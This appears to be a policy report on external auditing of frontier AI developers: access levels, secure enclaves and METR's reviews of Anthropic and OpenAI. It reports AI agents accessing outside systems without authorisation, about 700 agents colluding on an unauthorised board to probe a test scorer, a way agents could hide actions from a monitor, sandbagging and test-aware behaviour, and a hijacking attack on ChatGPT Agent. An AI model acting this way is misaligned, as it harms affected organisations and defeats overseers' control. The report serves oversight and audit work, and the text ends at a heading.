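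Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They say little about when to require the two highest levels, except that deeper audits make more sense where mistakes would have serious consequences or companies have strong incentives to cut corners.

Their forecast for AAL-2 now looks somewhat optimistic. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is a good example of AAL-1, since METR tested one model for a limited time and accepted OpenAI's statements about the model's training. Other projects have looked beyond public products, as AAL-2 requires. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including raw reasoning traces. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise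 in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. But the risk report covered only one month and relied partly on companies' statements, and the exercise examined one safeguard. AAL-2 would combine such work with months of checking logs, tests and decisions across a company.

### Model access, information and time

The assurance levels combine several things that a developer can grant separately. Charnock and colleagues, who deal only with tests for dangerous capabilities, distinguish access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. They are mainly concerned with false negatives, where the evaluator misses a dangerous capability that the model has.

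More access to the model gives the evaluator more ways to elicit an ability. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of giving the key step in a dangerous procedure each time it is asked. An evaluator who asks ten times has only an 18% chance (1 − 0.98^10) of seeing it, but a user who asks 200 times has a 98% chance. If the evaluator can see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next word, they may be able to calculate the 2% directly. This works best when the answer is short and the evaluator knows what to look for.

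Fine-tuning (further training on a few examples) can bring out abilities that prompting does not, as it did with the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging models. With white-box access, evaluators can also change the model's internal activity while it runs, or choose what the extra training rewards. Charnock and colleagues cite research on openly available models in which such methods uncovered harmful behaviour that ordinary prompting had missed. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

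Information helps the evaluator decide where to look and how to read the results. Charnock and colleagues divide it into four types:

- **Training data.** If the evaluator knows that the training data included a lot of virology, they can write more tests on virology.
- **Deployment settings.** A model that fails a task alone may succeed with the search tools that customers get.
- **The developer's own test results.** If the developer's staff got 60% on a test and the evaluator got 35%, the evaluator has probably not drawn out the model's full ability.
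- **Safeguards.** Details of how a filter works help the evaluator find requests that it would miss.

A developer can provide each type in more or less detail. For its own test results, it might only assert that they don't contradict the evaluator's findings, or it might describe its methods or hand over the full reports and transcripts. An assertion is less useful because the evaluator cannot tell whether the developer's staff also tested the model badly.

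Evaluators need time because tests of AI systems often fail for mundane technical reasons. If a model scores zero because the test software crashed whenever the model tried to open a file, an evaluator with a week may conclude that the model can't do the task, while one with a month can find the fault and rerun the test. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems. They report that outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A drawback of longer evaluations is that the developer may keep changing the model, so that the released version differs from the one tested.

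More of one kind of access can partly make up for a lack of another. For instance, log-probabilities let an evaluator get a precise result from fewer attempts, which saves time. But a month of prompting may not reveal a hidden behaviour that white-box methods would expose, and an evaluator with only four days cannot read a thousand pages of internal reports.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into three access levels. At Access Level 1, the evaluator gets black-box access to versions that do not refuse requests, raw reasoning traces, basic information and at least 20 business days. They think this may be enough for minor updates or low-risk models. Access Level 2, which they consider clearly within developers' reach, adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and more detail about the model's tools and the developer's tests. It suits models much more capable than their predecessors.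 Access Level 3 adds white-box access, full internal reports and more than 20 business days. The evaluators in the two Claude evaluations had much less time than even Access Level 1 requires.

These access levels describe what an evaluator received, while the assurance levels describe how confident an auditor can be about a company. An evaluator with everything in Access Level 3 for one model would still know almost nothing about the company's other models, and could not give the high assurance of AAL-3. The two papers also classify model access differently. Brundage and colleagues include logits, the raw scores used to calculate a model's word probabilities, at AAL-1, where access is otherwise black-box, while Charnock and colleagues class them as grey-box. An assessor should therefore list what they received as well as naming a level.

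### From conclusion to access

The table applies both papers to five conclusions an assessor might want to reach. Its assurance levels follow the methods and example conclusions in Brundage et al.

| Conclusion | Type of check | Access needed | Lowest suitable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reported score is correct | Verification | The complete log of the test, the grading rules, the version tested and a way to repeat part of the test | AAL-2 |
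| The tested model is the deployed one | Verification | The weights and the deployment records, or responses from both models for a statistical comparison; monitoring for later changes | AAL-2 |
| The company followed its release rule | Verification | A full list of releases, dated test results and decisions, and interviews with the people involved | AAL-2 |
| A dangerous ability is below a threshold | Evaluation | A version without safeguards, reasoning traces, good tools, the developer's own results and enough time; fine-tuning or white-box access if the model may be sandbagging | AAL-1 for "we found no evidence of it"; AAL-2 or higher for more confidence |
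| No undisclosed training took place | Verification | A complete list of chips, an account of what they did, and authority to inspect any system | AAL-3 for large runs; AAL-4 for small runs or a company that may be cheating |

The table assumes that the company has written a clear release rule, such as one requiring a committee to see the test results before each launch. If the rule instead required the remaining risk to be acceptable, the assessor would also need to do an evaluation, with the access described in the fourth row. Gomez and colleagues, writing about audits inside AI companies, distinguish structural information, such as policies and organisation charts, from operational information, such as incident records and staff interviews. The assessor needs operational information to find out whether anyone followed the rule.

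Verification can need more or less access than evaluation, depending on the claim. Verifying a claim about one recorded event requires the least access of any check in the table, and verifying that something never happened requires the most. Evaluation falls in between, and the access it needs depends on how skilled a user, or how deceptive a model, the assessor has to allow for.

The opposite conclusion is often much easier to reach, since a single dangerous answer or dated email may be enough. An assessor can also find that an argument fails without establishing the truth. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found that part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's objections included the small sample and the wording of a survey about how people used the model. An assessor can find such flaws mainly by reading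 the argument and its data, but would need much more to conclude that the risk itself was high or low.

### Protecting secrets during an assessment

Developers have strong reasons to limit access. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out that the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that anyone who obtains a model's weights obtains most of its value. Governments also worry that criminals or rival states will steal the weights.

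Assessors also need to keep their test questions secret. If they send the questions to a developer's service, the developer can read them, and the questions may end up in the training data of the next model. That model may then score well because it was trained on the answers. Developers sometimes promise not to store the questions, but assessors can't easily check whether they keep that promise.

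Many protections are ordinary office procedures. The developer can lend the assessor a monitored laptop, or let the assessor read documents in a room on its premises without taking copies. It can also issue accounts that expire automatically and give access only to the files needed for the assessment, and log which files the assessor opens. Developers back these measures with contracts and redactions. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries already use on-site reading rooms, escorts and background checks on visitors.

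Companies considering a merger have a similar problem, because they need to examine each other's prices and customers but will remain competitors if the deal fails. They often appoint a "clean team", whose members see the confidential material but take no part in decisions where it could give their employer an unfair advantage. An auditor of several AI developers could keep a separate team for each. It could also divide one developer's secrets, so that one person sees the training data and another sees the security plans. Each person could then leak less, but would also be less likely to notice how the parts interact.

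Ordinary protections like these have already let METR work with real secrets at Anthropic and other companies. But they depend on people keeping their word, and they take up vetted specialists' time. They also do little to help an assessor hide test questions from the developer.

#### Analysing data without seeing it

Software can let an assessor learn something from data without reading it. The owner publishes mock data, which has the same format as the real data but invented contents. The assessor writes analysis code and tests it on the mock data. The owner then checks the code, runs it on the real data and returns only the result.

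OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, built a program for this called PySyft. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2023 pilot in which outside researchers used it to study the video platform Dailymotion's data on which videos people were shown, without seeing the data. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, used PySyft in the same way to look for harmful material in a model's private training data. An assessor might use such a search to check whether a model could have learned dangerous knowledge. But the result is only as reliable as the data the owner loads, and the assessor cannot easily spot a missing file in data they never see.

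#### Secure enclaves

With a secure enclave, the developer and the assessor can both keep their secrets. An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. It relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into the chip. The process has four main steps:

1. The developer and the assessor agree on the software that will run the test.
2. The chip produces a digital fingerprint of the software in the enclave and signs it with a key that only a genuine chip could have. Both sides check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on.
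3. The developer sends in its model and the assessor sends in the questions, both encrypted. The chip also encrypts everything that the enclave holds in memory.
4. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down, which destroys its temporary keys.

The signature proves which software is running, but not that the software is safe. A program with a hidden instruction to copy the questions elsewhere could have a valid fingerprint, so each side has to inspect the other's code. If the code contains trade secrets, one option is to let the developer black out parts of it, provided that an automatic check confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding and multiplying numbers, which cannot send data out.

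OpenMined tried an enclave in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a rehearsal with public stand-ins. GPT-2, an old and openly available model, replaced Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public biology dataset replaced the institute's confidential questions. The process took 28 minutes. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call. The test showed that two organisations could work through the procedure together, but there was nothing secret for the enclave to protect.

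In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave without seeing its weights, while Google could not see their questions. AVERI, a nonprofit institute for AI auditing, tested the model with unused questions from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* presents this as the milestone that the 2024 test did not reach, because this time both sides had real secrets to protect.

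The technical report by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, discloses the gaps. The evaluators could not inspect everything that ran, because replacing all of Google's private code with open code would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild every part of the operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and checked the enclave's report about itself.

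This last point matters because an enclave normally protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not conspire. Here the cloud provider was also the developer under test. Google had little obvious reason to cheat in a demonstration, and the arrangement was still better than sending it the questions openly. But a sceptic would want a different company to run the enclave, or at least to check the enclave's report. Staff of Google and all its partners co-wrote the report on the demonstration, so an independent attempt to break the system would also be useful.

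The model ran on a single Nvidia H100, an AI chip. The largest models need many chips working together, and nobody in the project has yet shown that the method works across them. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about a model's design. The pilot also protected only a black-box test, which used secret questions and examined the model's answers. It did not try the white-box methods that evaluators would need to look for sandbagging.

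#### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could first publish a commitment, a digital fingerprint that ties the developer to one version of its model without disclosing the weights. It could later publish a proof that the model with this fingerprint scored 95% on a given test. Anyone could check the proof, so no auditor would have to see the model.

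Brundage and colleagues report that researchers are working on such proofs for properties like fairness and privacy, but that the proofs take too much computing for practical use at scale. Even an efficient proof would cover only the statement it was written for. It would not show that the 95% was good enough, that customers were using the same model, or that the developer had no other model. To show that it had no other model, the developer would also have to account for its computing, perhaps with a "proof of training" that a given set of chips was in use training a particular model.

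Brundage and colleagues also suggest data diodes, devices that let information flow in only one direction. A diode could keep sending an auditor a small, agreed signal that a data centre was still running an audited model and not training a new one. Because nothing could travel back through it, hackers could not use it to get in. They list data diodes among the technologies that need research and pilots before anyone can give high assurance about a whole company.

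For the more modest conclusions, human work may now be a bigger obstacle than computing speed. In the 2026 report, Trask and colleagues say that the enclave causes a slowdown of less than 5%, and that legal agreements and code review have become the main bottleneck. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluation methods that could inform voluntary standards. Standard procedures could save developers and assessors from negotiating each test from scratch.

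## What have assessors learned from inside access?

The nonprofit METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026, according to *Updates*, its list of publications. These reports suit outside assessment because they contain facts to verify and an argument to evaluate. METR repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but it sometimes thought Anthropic's reasons were poor. Assessors have also used inside access to study four companies at once, to check OpenAI's account of a hacking incident, and to attack an OpenAI product.

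### The summer 2025 pilot

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and found it very low but not fully negligible. This conclusion rested on three claims about Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's leading models that summer: it was unreliable at complex tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of work alone, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations. The report then examined nine ways sabotage might happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data.

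METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes what Anthropic gave METR. On 20 August, a small team at METR received an unredacted draft. The team also received sample data from Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour, and the internal evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below the company's threshold for dangerous autonomy. Anthropic also let METR speak to Apollo Research, another organisation that tests models, about what Apollo had seen in an early version of Opus 4.

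METR's most concrete result came from a follow-up question rather than from inspecting Anthropic's training records. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, like the one OpenAI had answered for GPT-5, and then requested more detail on five subjects. One was whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, which can make the chain of thought a less reliable guide to what the model intends. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

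METR also tried to check the checklist answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's, so this check provided very little evidence.

METR had to take other facts on trust. To show that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic estimated the increase in "effective compute", the computation needed to reach a given performance with a fixed set of algorithms. METR saw the estimate and some of the method behind it but could not verify its accuracy. The estimate was among the few redacted details that METR considered material to its assessment.

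In its evaluation, METR rated the main claims for the quality of the reasoning and the adequacy of the information. It called a problem "significant" if it created real doubt about a claim, and "critical" if it was likely to affect the report's main conclusion. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems. After Anthropic revised its report, the final review listed 9 minor and 3 significant problems, some of them new, and no critical ones.

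Two of the significant problems concerned what a model can do without thinking in writing. Anthropic had argued that a model would struggle to devise a strategy for hiding its motives without reasoning about it in writing, which people or software would then notice. METR replied that keeping quiet about a goal might need no strategy at all. A model might do it by something like instinct, especially if training had discouraged it from mentioning such goals, which is why the correction about training pressure mattered. Similarly, a model might recognise a test without writing that it had, so its good behaviour in tests was weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed. The third problem was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research or poisoning its training data. That difficulty depends heavily on the company's own precautions, and METR thought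 current models might conceivably succeed if there were none.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was low, partly because of its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. METR's rating system measured whether the evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion. Nobody had set a limit on how much risk a developer may take, so METR did not judge whether a "very low" risk of catastrophe was acceptable.

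Anthropic also asked METR to comment on the passages it planned to remove from the public version. METR compared the two versions and found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified, mostly by the need to keep technical details from competitors and people who might misuse them. Readers therefore had an outside assessor's word that Anthropic had removed nothing beyond the marked passages.

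### Claude Opus 4.6 and an incident nobody had found

In early 2026 Anthropic wrote a similar sabotage report for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy and other material, and reviewed two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March. It expected Anthropic to revise the public text to match the second. METR agreed with the conclusion in both versions that the risk was very low, but considered several of the supporting claims weak. It gave some weight to the model's weeks of use without a major incident.

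That last observation did not require inside access. It was also less reassuring than it seemed, because an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real organisation's systems in January and Anthropic did not yet know about it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that its staff found the January incident by accident. In July, Anthropic had disclosed three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had found these three cases by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained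 the January incident.

Anthropic then searched far more widely. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The January incident illustrates why "we know of no serious incidents" is weak evidence from a company that has not searched its records thoroughly. It does not refute METR's argument from March, which was about public use, because the model in the incident was taking a test and lacked the cybersecurity safeguards of the released version. METR had already advised Anthropic, in its review of the 2025 pilot, to put more effort into collecting incidents and to share them with reviewers. The later search still relied on Anthropic's own filters and model, so outsiders have to trust that it missed nothing.

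### A conclusion without enough evidence

METR made its sharpest criticism of a risk report in a May 2026 review that drew on non-public material. METR found that one section of Anthropic's February risk report did not support its own conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development.

Much of the argument relied on a survey about how people used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer to a question as a "no". This was a small failure of verification. METR thought the survey would have been poor evidence even with a perfect count, because few people took part, the answer options were too coarse, and its own earlier research had found that people answer such questions unreliably. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up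 AI research before it could do all of the work, so evidence that the model could not fully automate research would not be enough.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had only had the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field of research. Neither depended on the confidential material. Inside access helped METR examine Anthropic's argument, but METR based its view of the risk largely on other evidence.

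METR published two versions of the review, one of the report as Anthropic first submitted it and one that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found the evidence inadequate. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. METR recommended a larger survey with better wording and finer answer options, and asked Anthropic to publish other measures that might give an earlier sign of accelerating research.

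### Two views of the August 2026 report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, with very different amounts of access for each. The report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its misalignment section on eight claims. It argues, for example, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that unnoticed severe misalignment is very unlikely to affect everything a model does, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model misbehaved only in certain situations. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, behavioural tests, and automated monitoring of how Anthropic's staff use the models.

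Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument in October using only the internal version of the report. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Under these conditions a reviewer can evaluate the reasoning but has to accept the facts. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in a heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. Anthropic could have blocked publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers wrote that they had changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

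METR had much deeper access for its review of the section on automated research. The review was part of a larger project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up AI development. METR worked on the project from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic provided data on training and computing, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

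METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. One of METR's main measurements used Anthropic's index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, but stressed that this share was very uncertain.

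METR gave two reasons why the index might exaggerate the pace of progress. Its tasks are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly at work that is harder to grade. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But the pace could also rise further if AI takes over more of the research.

Employees gave far higher figures. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reported that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these informal Slack polls as very weak evidence. People had answered with little thought, and researchers feeling twelve times as productive does not mean that the company moves twelve times as fast. The polls pointed towards a much more alarming conclusion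 than METR's own, but in May METR had also distrusted a survey that favoured Anthropic's reassuring conclusion.

The unreleased models are the clearest case of information that outsiders lacked. Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October. Anthropic's published safety report for another model, Haiku 5.5, had put the company's acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR explained that its own figure was higher because it included the newer models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz thought that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, but that the data from the internal models ruled this out. However, 1.7 lies well inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the extra data did much more to narrow the plausible explanations than to change the estimate.

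Readers can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of what might slow progress down. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it said that it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the project and was not confident in this conclusion. Without the evidence, outsiders have no good way to decide how much to believe it.

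Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drove the acceleration would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. He added that METR had been free to reach its own conclusions, and that many of them matched his.

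#### The early warning threshold

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR applied what it had learned. It agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

These two judgements are compatible, since a company sets an early warning threshold to notice a danger before it becomes serious. But the disagreement is still substantial. Anthropic wrote the threshold and had updated it since the February report, yet an assessor with access to much of the same evidence could not rule out that the company had already passed it. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, saying that from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to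 have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

The disagreement is probably about what counts as acceleration as well as about the data. METR's finding of roughly two years' progress in one resembles the definition of a "highly capable" model in Anthropic's February policy. But that definition uses the pace of 2018 to 2024 as its baseline, while METR compared the last year with 2024 to 2025. Progress could be twice as fast as one baseline but not the other, so an assessor would have to settle which to use before giving a verdict.

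The review did not immediately change Anthropic's position. McCandlish wrote on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood relative to its policy, along with new safety and security measures.

### Four companies at once

All of the reviews above began with something Anthropic had written. For the Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR chose the question. The report examined whether AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

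Each company gave METR access to its best internal models and non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was advancing. METR tested the models, wrote a private report for each company, and asked which confidential details it could publish. It then wrote the public report.

METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. An agent has the means if it can carry out the necessary steps, a motive if it might try, and an opportunity if the company's safeguards might fail to stop it. METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one robust enough to survive serious efforts to find it and shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months as the models improved.

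This is compatible with METR's agreement in March that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophic sabotage. A few agents running without permission for a short time would be a serious failure of control, but far from a catastrophe.

The exercise was mostly evaluation. METR's scale ran from small deployments to highly robust ones, and no outside body had decided which point on the scale would be unacceptable. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the public report does little to help customers judge which company controls its agents best.

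METR disclosed what might have softened its findings. Any company could have left the pilot without the public being told, until it approved the use of its information. METR accepted most redactions and sometimes omitted unflattering claims that were neither firmly established nor particularly relevant to the risk. These choices helped persuade companies to take part, and METR stood by its conclusions. But the choices probably made the report more favorable to the companies than one based on the same evidence by an assessor who did not need their goodwill.

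### The attack on Hugging Face

After an incident, an assessor has a different task, because there is already an account of events to check. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

On 26 August, the day OpenAI published its report, METR published a *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in the incident. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

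Hugging Face could see from its own records that someone had broken in, but it would have struggled to learn why without evidence of what the agents had written to themselves and to each other. The motive affects what would prevent a repeat. If the agents had simply wanted the answers, storing the answers more securely might be enough, but agents that want to know how they are being scored could cause trouble in almost any test.

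This investigation was verification, with no standard to pass or fail. Like any investigation that uses a company's logs, it was limited to the records the company had found. Anthropic had missed a whole set of transcripts by accident that same summer. A model's written reasoning may not reveal its real reasons, so METR's account of the motive is less certain than its count of the messages.

OpenAI was already rewriting its safety framework when METR's findings appeared, so the findings cannot simply be credited with that change. They did give other people a second account to rely on. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president discussed the attack before a subcommittee on 30 September. He told the senators that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what AI systems had been observed to do.

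### Government testers and ChatGPT Agent

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a flaw in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI could fix almost immediately. OpenAI released the agent, which can use a web browser and other software on a person's behalf, in July 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how early access helped the center's testers understand how the system was built. They then attacked the released version.

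The testers found two previously unknown security flaws. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session, and to impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. The flaws were of a kind familiar from ordinary software. To get past OpenAI's protections, the testers combined them with a hijacking attack, which tricks an agent into following someone else's instructions. The combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

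This was an evaluation, and it needed no elaborate standard because nobody would defend a product that lets a stranger take over a customer's session. Early access probably saved the testers time. But their successful attack was on a product that was already public, so a talented outsider, including a criminal, might eventually have found the same flaws.

### How much of this was due to access?

Some of these findings depended on inside access. Without it, assessors could not have included Anthropic's unreleased models in a measurement of its progress or tested the internal agents of four companies. It is much harder to work out how much access improved the assessments overall, because nobody carried out the same assessment both with and without it.

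METR's two reviews of the August report differed in subject as well as access, so it is hard to tell how much access affected their conclusions. The reviewers who had only the report affirmed that the risk was low, while those with deep access also suspected that Anthropic had crossed a threshold. But the two groups reviewed different sections, and someone with no special access might have disagreed with the second section too. Anthropic's figure of 1.7 and METR's 1.9 come closer to showing the effect of access, since the newer models explain the difference, but that is a single estimate and the change was small.

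Sometimes an outsider's presence was itself useful. Anthropic corrected its claim about training pressure after persistent questioning, and it found its fourth incident while preparing files for someone else to read. A demanding internal auditor might have had the same effect, but Anthropic's own staff had not caught either problem earlier.

The cases are also a skewed sample, because every company in them agreed to cooperate. Companies with a lot to hide have less reason to agree. Even if deep access mostly confirms what cooperative developers say, it may uncover much worse problems at a developer that would never volunteer.

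Assessors could learn more about the value of access with little extra work. Before opening any confidential file, they could write down their verdict on the public evidence, with a probability, and later publish it beside their final verdict. After a few dozen assessments, readers could see how often the private material had changed an assessor's mind, and in which direction.

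## Who controls what assessors see and publish?

A developer can influence the result of an outside assessment through the terms on which it grants access. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text before METR could publish it. They informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone in response to the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* gives a similar warning about METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude, which METR did entirely under non-disclosure agreements.

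The most important terms are who chooses and pays the assessor, what the assessment covers, which staff the assessor may question, who approves the text, and whether the assessor can dispute redactions.

### Approval, redaction and quieter influence

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with assessors. Under these terms, an assessor could publish research only after OpenAI approved it in writing. Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models, anything the assessor produced using those models, and the terms of the contract. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ended after two years, except for trade secrets.

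Such terms do less harm when an assessor tests a model shortly before release, because much of the information soon becomes public. They are a bigger problem for models that a company uses only internally. An assessor who caught such a model sabotaging safety research would need the company's permission to say so.

Assessors may also soften a report without being told to. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, METR and Redwood Research edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack after feedback from OpenAI, which also redacted non-public information. The two assessors stood by their findings and said that the report had lost nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers from inviting assessors after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted,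 edited and redacted the report. A better contract would not remove that pressure, because a developer could still decide not to invite anyone next time.

OpenAI's control over time and data also mattered. The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that the investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers.

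METR and Redwood accepted stricter publication terms when they attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages of their findings, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the assessors could not independently disclose any redactions. Readers of such a summary cannot tell how much was left out. METR and Redwood expected more transparency in future.

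Even a right to dispute redactions covers only text that someone wrote and then removed. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on non-public evidence that it only summarised, and contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026) states that METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

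### Why developers want control

Developers have good reasons to keep some information private. People familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that AI companies were worried about embedded assessors taking proprietary information to rivals. The companies were discussing whether their own employees should observe the assessors at work, and whether to stop an assessor embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

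Security and privacy are also reasons to limit what assessors see and publish. In the monitoring exercise, METR and Redwood found a way for an agent to keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored. If they had published the details before OpenAI fixed the flaw, an attacker could have used them. Developers also store customers' private conversations, which an assessor may see when reading transcripts from ordinary use.

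These reasons justify removing particular facts from a report, but not a veto over its conclusions. METR considers it reasonable for developers to check reports for secrets, and it has its own rules to prevent leaks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only certain METR staff may see.

Anthropic has accepted narrower review rights in other research. In 2026, METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude using software that protects users' privacy. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, the company could review their work only for user privacy, information that might help people misuse the models, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Accuracy is probably the hardest of these grounds to keep narrow, because a company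 can present a disagreement about interpretation as a factual correction.

The hardest disputes arise when a trade secret is also evidence of risk, like the material Anthropic redacted from METR's study of the company's accelerating research that autumn.

### The October negotiations

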